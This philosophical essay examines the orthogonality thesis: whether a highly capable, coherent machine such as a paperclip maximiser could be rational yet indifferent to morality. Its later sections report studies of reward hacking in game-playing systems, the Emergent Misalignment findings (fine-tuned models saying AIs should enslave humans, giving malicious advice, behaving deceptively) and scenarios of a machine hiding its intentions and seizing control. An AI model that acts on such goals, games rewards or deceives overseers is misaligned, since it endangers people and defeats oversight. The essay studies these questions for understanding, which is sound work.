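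People's intuitions also seem to change as the agent becomes stranger. Hopster describes experiments by Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) on moral disagreement. When the individuals who disagreed came from the participants' own culture, participants tended to think that at least one side must be mistaken. They were less inclined to think so when one individual came from a very different culture, and still less when one was an alien. Hopster calls people "cultural absolutists, but galactic relativists". On this evidence, ordinary moral thought might condemn Caligula's reasoning and not the machine's. But Hopster grants that ordinary beliefs about morality may be wrong, and the experiments measure how people talk about disagreement, which can't establish what reason requires of aliens.

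One can condemn Caligula without calling him irrational. A commenter on a blog post by exapologist (2013), *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, says that part of Street's reply is to separate moral reasons from a person's overall reasons. Torture could then be immoral even if Caligula had no overall reason to stop. The commenter also wonders whether such creatures might be like smarter sharks or crocodiles, and not moral agents at all. A moral realist who isn't a rationalist can say that the machine reasons perfectly well and still does something terribly wrong. Step 3 would not threaten morality on her view, because she doesn't think moral truths have to bind every rational mind.

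### Agents and shmagents

Constitutivists try to show that Caligula and the machine are bound by moral norms simply because they act. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) says that this strategy needs two claims: that we can derive the norms of rationality and morality from what makes something an agent, and that being an agent isn't optional. Korsgaard thinks that an agent constitutes herself in acting, which means roughly that she makes herself into a unified author of what she does. J. David Velleman thinks that action aims at intelligibility, or doing what makes sense to oneself. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, written thirty years after *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith says that his earlier book gave the wrong account of how we can criticise what people want for its own sake, and that the metaphysics of agency offers a more promising one.

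The strategy is appealing because it seems to leave no room for asking "why should I?" Someone playing chess can't sensibly ask why she should follow the rules, because if she doesn't, she isn't playing chess. If moral norms are the rules of acting, nobody can act without being subject to them.

David Enoch replies that the rules of agency give us reasons only if we have a reason to be agents, just as the rules of chess give someone reasons only if she has a reason to play. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines a "shmagent", who is very much like an agent but lacks whatever is supposed to make agents subject to these norms. Ferrero quotes the shmagent's answer to Korsgaard: "Perhaps I can't act without aiming at self-constitution, but why should I act?" The shmagent is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, illustrates the objection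 with a chess player in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing her rook may be the best move under the rules, but she should leave the building.

Ferrero answers that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable in two ways. First, we act as agents in everything we do on purpose, including playing chess or giving it up. Second, we use our agency even when we ask whether we have a reason to go on being agents, because weighing reasons is part of what agents do, whereas a chess player can stop playing to think about whether chess is worthwhile. So a shmagent who seriously asks for a reason is already an agent.

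Enoch had anticipated this and suggested that the shmagent might take part in agency half-heartedly, without accepting agency's aims as its own. Similarly, a prisoner forced at gunpoint to move the pieces in a chess game might make every move a real player would make while caring nothing about winning. Ferrero replies that the prisoner is pretending to play chess, which he can do without playing it. But pretending is itself something people do on purpose, so he can't pretend to act without acting.

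Silverstein defends constitutivism too, but thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word for agency, since we escape it every night by falling asleep. We can leave it on purpose only by acting, but he can likewise leave his office only by doing something in it, and he isn't trapped there. An agent can ask whether to stay an agent, for example when she decides whether to have a general anaesthetic, and she can use the norms of agency to answer. But a non-agent can't ask for reasons to become an agent, because it can't do anything for a reason. On the view of action that Korsgaard and Velleman share, this is true of squirrels, which do things but never for a reason. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* makes the related point that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

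According to Silverstein, Enoch maintained in a later paper, *Shmagency revisited* (2011), that the question "why should I be an agent rather than a shmagent?" makes sense on the face of it. Silverstein thinks it makes sense only because we hear it as a question asked by an agent. He seems to be right, and if so, the shmagent can't win the argument with the constitutivist.

### The shmagent as a machine

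But a shmagent can also be a physical thing, and Ferrero grants that things entirely indifferent to the standards of agency can exist. If one of them produced the shmagent's speech, he says, it would threaten constitutivism no more than a parrot taught to recite the speech.

Suppose the killing machine isn't an agent by the constitutivist's standards. Then it has no reasons for action to ignore, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that reason binds every agent. Unlike a parrot, though, it still kills everyone in the building. The reply to Enoch shows that a non-agent can't raise a philosophical challenge, but the machine doesn't need to raise one to carry out its plan.

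Suppose instead that the machine is an agent. It then falls under whatever norms follow from agency. Ferrero describes a full agent as one that can shape its conduct in response to its appreciation of reasons, and can ask for reasons and give them. The machine seems to do most of this. It changes its plans when it learns that the factory might close, and it can answer objections to the argument against killing. It also seems to satisfy Velleman's aim, because killing people who are in the way of more paperclips makes complete sense for a machine that wants paperclips. It seems to satisfy Korsgaard's too, since an agent with only one final goal looks about as unified as anything could be. She thinks real unity requires moral principles, but someone would have to show what the machine lacks without them. Ferrero doesn't try to derive any particular norms from agency, and Silverstein notes that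 other philosophers think agency's constitutive aim is too thin to yield substantial norms.

The machine also casts doubt on a claim that Ferrero and Silverstein both use against Enoch. Ferrero says that something truly indifferent to the standards of agency would look like an agent for long only in extraordinary circumstances. Silverstein says that removing what makes agents agents, while keeping everything else the same, is like imagining a game just like chess except that it has no board, no pieces and different rules. The claim is plausible if the standards are minimal, such as forming consistent plans and taking the means to one's ends, because a system that didn't meet them would soon stop looking like an agent. But if the standards include respect for other people, Armstrong's predictor with its goal module would fail them and still ask questions, keep to schedules, bargain with suppliers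 and hide its intentions for years. Its resemblance to an agent would not be a coincidence, because planning well produces that behaviour.

So the constitutivist has to choose how demanding the standards of agency are. If they are minimal, anything that behaves like an agent is plausibly one, but the machine meets them and still kills. The machine does violate more demanding standards, but those no longer explain why things look and behave like agents. A constitutivist could avoid this choice by showing that the minimal standards entail the demanding ones. Gewirth tried to do this, but his derivation doesn't seem to succeed as it stands.

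### The brilliant creationist

Some critics doubt that we learn anything from imagining a brilliant paperclip maximiser, because we can just as easily imagine a brilliant reasoner who denies evolution, and a few may even exist. We would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution, since it would reason well in general and the evidence is overwhelming. If it would also see that paperclips aren't worth making, imagining a machine that doesn't see this proves nothing.

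The critics are right that imagining something doesn't show that it is possible. For centuries people looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass, and presumably imagined finding one, but in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that none exists. Merely picturing a fully rational machine that ignores a sound moral argument is similarly poor evidence for step 2.

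However, the comparison fails as an objection to step 1 or to the prediction. A machine that really disbelieved in evolution would make worse predictions, for example about how fast bacteria would become resistant to a new antibiotic. But a machine that wants paperclips needn't get anything wrong about bacteria or any other observable fact.

The difference shows when we try to build both machines from Armstrong's parts. To build the paperclip maximiser, we connect a goal module to an accurate predictor. To build the brilliant creationist, we might add a part that prints "evolution is false" whenever someone asks. But the predictor would still use evolution to predict the bacteria, so the machine would deny evolution without disbelieving it. If we also removed evolution from the predictor, the machine would be less brilliant. The goal of making paperclips raises no similar difficulty.

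The critics could reply that a general reasoner would discover moral truths just as it would discover mathematical ones. Perhaps it would, but Armstrong's goal module would still count only paperclips. The creationist analogy works only if knowing what is worth doing would change what the machine does, as knowing about evolution changes what it predicts.

### Could we interpret the machine?

The philosopher Donald Davidson's work suggests a more fundamental doubt about step 1, which describes the machine as understanding an argument. Davidson held that we can work out what someone means, believes and wants only by assuming that she is largely rational and that most of what she believes is true. Suppose a stranger whose language we don't speak looks out at the rain and says a word. We guess that the word is about rain because we assume she can see it and has no reason to deceive us. Without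 such assumptions, the word could mean anything. Davidson went further and held that a creature nobody could interpret as largely rational wouldn't have beliefs or desires at all.

A mind indifferent to morality seems to pass this test, though a rationalist might hope otherwise. The machine agrees with us about doors, steel and the weather, and everything it does makes sense if it wants paperclips. We have been interpreting it without much trouble. Davidson also thought that an interpreter should, as far as possible, find people caring about what the interpreter thinks is good. The machine does worse here. Caligula presumably enjoys his dinner and dislikes toothache, while the machine shares none of our final goals. But it does want many of the things we want as means, such as energy and reliable information. It isn't clear that interpretation requires more than that, since we can usually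 tell what our enemies are trying to do.

If interpretation does require more, the machine has no beliefs or desires and understands nothing. It would then be like Bostrom's alien optimiser, which we can't call irrational and which may be just as dangerous. If interpretation doesn't require more, Davidson's view implies that the machine is *largely* rational. But Step 2 is the claim that it is fully rational, and a rationalist can accept that a largely rational machine has one enormous blind spot.

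### Who counts as rational?

Rationalists can beg the question too. Suppose Smith claims that all fully rational agents would come to want the same things, and we describe a coherent, well-informed machine that would go on wanting paperclips however long it reflected. If he answers that the machine can't be fully rational because it doesn't agree with the others, he has made agreement part of the definition of full rationality. No counterexample could then refute his claim, but we would learn nothing from it about what reasoning leads to.

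Yudkowsky objected to people who exclude strange minds "by definition" in the same way. Anti-realists can also exclude minds this way. Hopster wants to say that some moral judgements are objective because they follow from every moral agent's standpoint. He thinks it most sensible to conclude that the most extreme coherent eccentrics aren't moral agents. That may be a reasonable use of the term, but if we deny that people are moral agents whenever they dissent, agreement among moral agents is guaranteed.

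Excluding someone from the rational isn't always circular, however. Something is wrong with the Tortoise's thinking if he accepts "A" and "if A then B" but never concludes B, and we can state the standard he fails without mentioning the conclusion he rejects. A rationalist needs a similar standard for the machine, one that the machine fails and that doesn't mention morality. Gewirth's argument has the right form, since its charge against the machine is self-contradiction. Constitutivism would have it too if its standards of agency could be both minimal and demanding.

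Parfit, by contrast, doesn't offer a neutral standard. He thinks that some things simply are reasons, and that a coherent mind can miss them. His claim about agony is substantive and could be false, so he isn't making it true by definition. But he can't use it to convince someone who doubts that the machine has any such reason, just as Street can't convince Parfit by pointing to Caligula's coherence.

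A commenter under Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* suggested doing without the word "mind", and we could do the same with "rational". Both sides can agree that the machine predicts accurately, plans well, never contradicts itself and gives no weight to the deaths of the people in the building. They still disagree about whether those deaths are a reason for the machine to stop, even though nothing it wants would lead it to treat them as one. Answering that requires no further observation of the machine, because both sides already agree about everything it does.

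Anyone who uses the machine to refute rationalism has to argue that the deaths give it no reason, without simply assuming that reasons come from wants. Hopster thinks philosophers who want to revise large parts of ordinary moral thinking face a heavier burden of proof than those who vindicate it. If so, Gibbard's Caligula is a problem for Street, though the machine is less of a problem because people's intuitions about aliens are more relativist. Ferrero likewise says sceptics have to identify an inconsistency in constitutivism, not just point out that there might be one. This seems fair as long as constitutivists claim only that their strategy might work. If they claim that the machine is irrational, they have to state the norm it violates and derive it.

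A moral optimist who expects reason to stop the machine has to show that anything able to plan that well would also respond to moral reasons, and he can't do this by defining rationality so that the machine lacks it. Someone who says only that a capable machine might not respond to moral reasons has much less to prove. Armstrong's construction supplies much of the proof, provided that engineers can keep an accurate predictor and a goal separate, or combine them without the predictor's knowledge changing the goal.

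## What do trained AI systems show about separating goals from ability?

Engineers build today's AI systems by training a network of adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training changes the numbers little by little until the system does better by some measure. Engineers don't install a goal as a separate part, as in the design Armstrong imagined, where a goal module is connected to a predictor. This raises the question of whether goals and ability can still be separated in trained systems.

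A single capable system with a pointless goal would show that the combination is possible. We would have to compare many systems to find out whether ability and decent conduct tend to occur together, and we could not learn from this comparison what full rationality requires.

### Learning from reward

Dung thinks that one common training method already separates the two. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to do whatever earned it. In a simple case, training looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

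$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. Engineers who want a robot to knock boxes over instead of stacking them can change $r$ and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. Dung says engineers can train a system to excel at maximising more or less any reward function. One exception is a reward that comes too rarely. If a system earned points only by guessing a 20-digit password, it would almost never earn any, so it would have almost nothing to learn from.

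His best evidence comes from rewards that designers specified badly. Systems that play video games often find a way to collect points without playing the game as intended, such as by circling forever. Suppose a boat race gives 100 points for finishing, which ends the game, and 5 points for hitting a target that keeps reappearing. A boat that circles for ten minutes and hits the target every ten seconds scores 300 points. A system that gets better at scoring points therefore becomes less likely to finish the race.

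It is less clear that the reward is the system's *goal*. Suppose that engineers reward a robot for reaching a coin, and that in every training room the coin lies beside the window. A robot that heads for windows will earn the same reward as one that heads for coins, and we can't tell which we have until somebody moves the coin. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay about the limits of the orthogonality thesis, makes a similar point about people, who invented birth control even though evolution shaped them to reproduce. Dung uses a modest notion of a goal, on which saying that a system has a goal describes a pattern in its behaviour. But even on this notion, the robot's goal might be to reach windows. His argument still works as a claim about what is possible, since the robot that heads for windows is also skilled and has no interest in morality. It gives less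 support to the idea that designers can choose a system's goal by choosing its reward.

Dung doubts whether the argument extends to general ability. Skill at a video game is narrow, and he calls it an open question whether a wide variety of rewards could train a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only a few rewards could, the need for general ability would somewhat limit which rewards could be used in training and so, indirectly, which goals the system could have. He also isn't sure that his reasoning applies outside reinforcement learning. Some philosophers deny that a system can have goals if it has learned only from examples labelled with the right answer.

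These doubts matter for chatbots, the most general systems most people have used. Developers first train them to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make their answers more to people's liking. Much of their general ability seems to come from the first stage. So although many different rewards have produced skill at many different games, we haven't seen a similar variety of rewards each produce a general reasoner from scratch.

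### Can an AI lose its morals and keep its wits?

Railton (2020) hypothesizes that the two kinds of learning are fundamentally connected. In a passage that Dung quotes, he suggests that sensitivity to moral considerations could be a deep feature of highly intelligent systems, "not easily removed without serious impairment" to their other abilities. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones.

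Dung also mentions psychopaths, as possible real-life amoralists. The two uses are compatible, because a psychopath might describe other people's obligations accurately and still be worse than most people at, for example, learning from punishment. But human evidence is of limited use here, because the same brain circuits may happen to support both moral behavior and other abilities in people, and a machine needn't share those circuits. Railton's hypothesis predicts that if someone made a capable, well-behaved AI behave badly, it would get worse at other things as well.

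In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues did the first half of this experiment, though they weren't trying to test Railton's view. They took language models that already behaved acceptably and fine-tuned them, which means training them a little further, on a small set of 6,000 new examples. In each example, someone asks for help with a program and receives code with a security hole that the answer doesn't mention. None of the examples concerned politics, philosophy or the treatment of human beings.

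The researchers then asked the models about other subjects. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that one model, when asked for three philosophical thoughts, replied that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them. Other models gave malicious advice or behaved deceptively. According to the abstract that Willison (2025) copied onto his blog, the effect appeared in a range of models and was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training on numbers with superstitious associations or on bad advice about extreme sports can have a similar effect, so the training data doesn't have to be code.

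Betley and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why this happens. One explanation is that two habits would fit the training examples equally well. A model could learn to put security holes in code, or it could learn to harm the person it is helping. The holes in the examples look deliberate, so the second habit fits them naturally, and it also applies to questions about philosophy. Evans (2025), a coauthor of the paper, suggests in a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment* that the training pushes a model towards malice in one area while nothing pushes it to stay decent in the others. He reports that the effect is stronger in the newer GPT-4.1. It also appears in models that have had no training on human preferences, so that stage of training can't be its only cause.

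In a later version of the study, published in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) compared these models with others that had been "jailbroken", or trained to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken models complied, but they didn't show the same malice on other subjects. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests. So one of these models might refuse to help someone make poison, but suggest something dangerous to a bored person who asks for something to do.

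These results are evidence against the view that a trained system's values are stored separately and that an engineer can change one without affecting the rest. Jessica Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that agents in general don't divide neatly into a part that holds beliefs and a part that holds values. Armstrong's predictor with a goal module does divide that way, so it may be a poor guide to the machines people are building.

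The results show that different kinds of good conduct depend on one another, since a model that learned to sabotage code also became crueller in conversation. They do not support Railton, though, because his argument requires good conduct to depend on *intelligence*. If anything, they seem to count against him, because a small amount of training made the models malicious and they could still produce fluent answers. A proper test would compare the models' scores in subjects such as mathematics and history before and after the fine-tuning. Even a clear result would concern systems well short of superintelligence, and Railton could say that the dependence becomes important only at a higher level of intelligence.

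What a chatbot says can also differ from what it pursues. A model that writes that AIs should rule the world may not have that goal in Armstrong's sense. To find out, researchers would have to give it tools and opportunities in many different situations and see whether it tried to bring about AI rule.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), point to a case where chatbots did affect people. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the book's website, lists press reports from 2025 about people who developed delusions while talking to chatbots. The reports came from many outlets, mostly described different people and involved more than one company's AI. Yudkowsky and Soares take them as evidence that AIs steer in directions no developer intended, and as an example of the difference between understanding and caring. Presumably they mean that a chatbot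 could explain why it is harmful to encourage a delusion, then encourage one in its next conversation. Press reports can establish that this happens but not how often. It also isn't clear that the chatbot fails to care, because it may not recognise the delusion.

### Would capable models come to agree?

Railton's hypothesis would gain some support if AI systems came to favour the same decent things as they became more capable. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes correlation from convergence. Intelligence and motivation are *correlated* if knowing how intelligent an agent is helps us predict what it wants. They *converge* if more intelligent agents are more predictable. Researchers can look for convergence by asking many models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a library or a forest, and checking whether strong models agree with one another more often than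 weak ones.

The critic SE Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI* that the data developers use come overwhelmingly from human beings, and that each new AI system tends to resemble the ones before it. A larger model absorbs more of what is in its data, so we should expect strong models to resemble one another even if intelligence has no effect on goals. If weak models agreed on 60 choices out of 100 and strong ones on 90, shared data could explain the difference, so the result wouldn't show that intelligence leads to particular values.

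To separate these explanations, someone would have to train equally capable models on writing that expressed very different values and see whether the models still agreed. This would be hard to do thoroughly. Gyges thinks that keeping information about human values out of an AI's training would require leaving out all language. Malice also spread from code to conversation in models from different companies, but shared data could explain this similarity too, because in human writing, people who sabotage others' work presumably say cruel things more often than most people do.

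Bostrom warned that all the intelligence we know of comes from evolution on Earth, which may bias our view of what minds are like. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* replies that another cause might produce a different kind of mind, but also that evolution, or a close imitation of it, might be the only way to produce intelligence at all. If the second possibility is right, the minds people manage to build will be more like ours than the size of mind design space suggests. Similarly, if nobody can build a general reasoner without human text, then agreement due to shared data would matter a great deal in practice, even though it would be unimportant in theory.

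### From possible to likely

The post's main criticism is that people go from claiming that a hostile AI is possible to claiming that it is likely, or even nearly certain. To see how common this mistake was, its author ran a small poll on what the orthogonality thesis implies, and 14 of 16 people chose an answer in which intelligence and goals are unrelated or extremely weakly related. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The author admits that the samples were tiny and that a comment may have influenced the second poll, but the confusion seems real. Several published works also treat the thesis as a claim about what AIs will probably want.

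The post lists ways intelligence and good motives could go together even if reason doesn't require it. The most important may be that nearly all developers would prefer not to wipe out the world, so most will build decent systems if those are about as easy to build as any others. An AI may also be unable to model social life well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility, which would be a version of Railton's idea.

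The slide is easiest to see in a calculation. Let $f$ be the fraction of possible goals that would be safe for people, and suppose that training makes each safe goal $w$ times as likely as each unsafe one. The probability of getting a safe goal is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{wf}{wf + (1-f)}.$$

Suppose one goal in 100,000 is safe ($f = 1/100{,}000$). If training is equally likely to produce any goal ($w = 1$), the probability of getting a safe one is also one in 100,000. If training is 100,000 times as likely to produce any given safe goal as any given unsafe one ($w = 100{,}000$), the probability is about 50%, and if $w$ is 10 million, it is about 99%. Counting goals can establish only $f$, but the dispute about real machines is mostly about $w$, which depends on how people train them.

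Gyges accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of ignoring how AI systems are developed, and compares them to creationists who calculate the odds that a working protein would assemble itself by chance. Evolution changes existing proteins in small steps. The proteins with which we see red and green are about 96% similar, so a few changes to one can produce the other, however many useless proteins are possible. Developers likewise start from existing systems and make small changes, checking the results. Gyges accepts that an AI could have almost any goal, but he objects to the book's claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". He thinks this claim makes sense only if we imagine drawing a mind at random.

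The criticism fits some of Yudkowsky's earlier writing. In 2013 he argued that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing we consider worthwhile, but nobody plans to generate one randomly. The criticism isn't quite fair to the case he and Soares make now. In *Orthogonality*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they first argue that a brilliant mind with a pointless goal is possible. Their argument is similar to the one on Arbital, but uses tiny titanium cubes instead of paperclips.

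They then say that none of this bears on how easy it is to create an AI with a particular goal, and that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. So they agree that $w$ isn't 1, but they think it is low for a separate reason. The usual way to train an AI is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers in whatever direction reduces its errors. They claim that the only preferences this method makes especially easy to instil are complex, weird and unintended ones.

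Their main support for this claim is an analogy with natural selection, which "trained" our ancestors to reproduce but produced people who use contraception. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* objects that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals. A breeder who wants gentle dogs looks at each litter, picks the gentlest puppies and changes the method if it isn't working, which natural selection doesn't do. Breeding seems the closer comparison, and it suggests that developers will usually get something near what they select for, but not necessarily exactly that. For example, breeders who selected flat-faced dogs for their looks also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

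Yudkowsky and Soares argue that giving an AI nearly the right values is not good enough. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suppose that an AI picks up millions of preferences from its data, including a faint one for "free people getting what they want". It might then spend a billionth of the universe's resources on us, which would still be a great deal. But it could satisfy that preference in many ways. It could grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It could hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences would also interfere, much as people who love nature might still want to rid it of parasites that eat their hosts alive. Yudkowsky and Soares call caring about people in the right way a narrow target. They think people rushing to build a superintelligence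 are unlikely to hit it, though they don't claim that hitting it is impossible.

This is partly another counting argument, because a long list of bad outcomes doesn't show how probable each one is. The list is still a reply to anyone who assumes that a roughly humane AI would give us a roughly good future. Training might greatly favour goals that resemble ours and still miss the few that are safe.

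Evidence from present systems partly supports each side. Fine-tuning models on bad code unexpectedly led them to talk of enslaving humanity, which supports the view that training has effects nobody intends. But the models became malicious in ways familiar from human writing, and none developed an alien goal such as making titanium cubes. They had also behaved acceptably before the fine-tuning, so training can produce decent behaviour, at least in the situations people test. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't 95% nice, and that its behaviour in training reveals little about what it will do with far more options. If so, observing today's models can't refute their prediction about later ones or do much to confirm it.

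### Would intelligence replace the goal?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* agrees with Yudkowsky that weird minds are possible and that no argument compels a mind from zero assumptions. But it denies that a self-improving machine would keep making paperclips as its goal. "Paperclip" is a rough, human-scale concept, so as the machine's understanding of physics improves, it must keep working out which arrangements of matter count as paperclips. It must also resist changes to itself that would make it more effective but less committed to that goal. Its rivals can put the same effort into growing. Following the philosopher Nick Land, the essay concludes that competition favours machines that value intelligence for its own sake.

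The essay grants that a paperclip maximiser can seek intelligence as a means, just as a person can learn carpentry because she needs a table, but argues that small disadvantages would decide a long competition. If two machines start equal and the paperclip maximiser's growth factor is 1% smaller in every round, it will be less than 1% of its rival's size after 500 rounds. But after 20 rounds it will still be 82% of its rival's size, and with some luck it could take control then and stop the competition. The essay calls this possibility "the real crux", and answers that a machine which had defeated all its rivals would still need to think hard to stay in control. That seems true, but thinking hard to protect its paperclips wouldn't require the machine to stop wanting them.

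One commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence. Ants do extremely well by fitting their surroundings closely, the commenter argued, and huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might do well in a world where software can copy itself with almost no resources. The author answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

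Others objected that the orthogonality thesis is not about what competition produces. Arbital presents it as a claim about which agents can exist, which could be true even if some goals are more likely than others to win out under competition. This is right about the thesis, but the essay criticised people who use the thesis to make forecasts, and they do need to say which goals selection would favour.

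The essay gives no reason to hope that intelligence will make machines moral, as its author says repeatedly. A machine that wanted above all to become more intelligent would have no more reason than the paperclip maximiser to spare people, and it might harm them to get the electricity they use.
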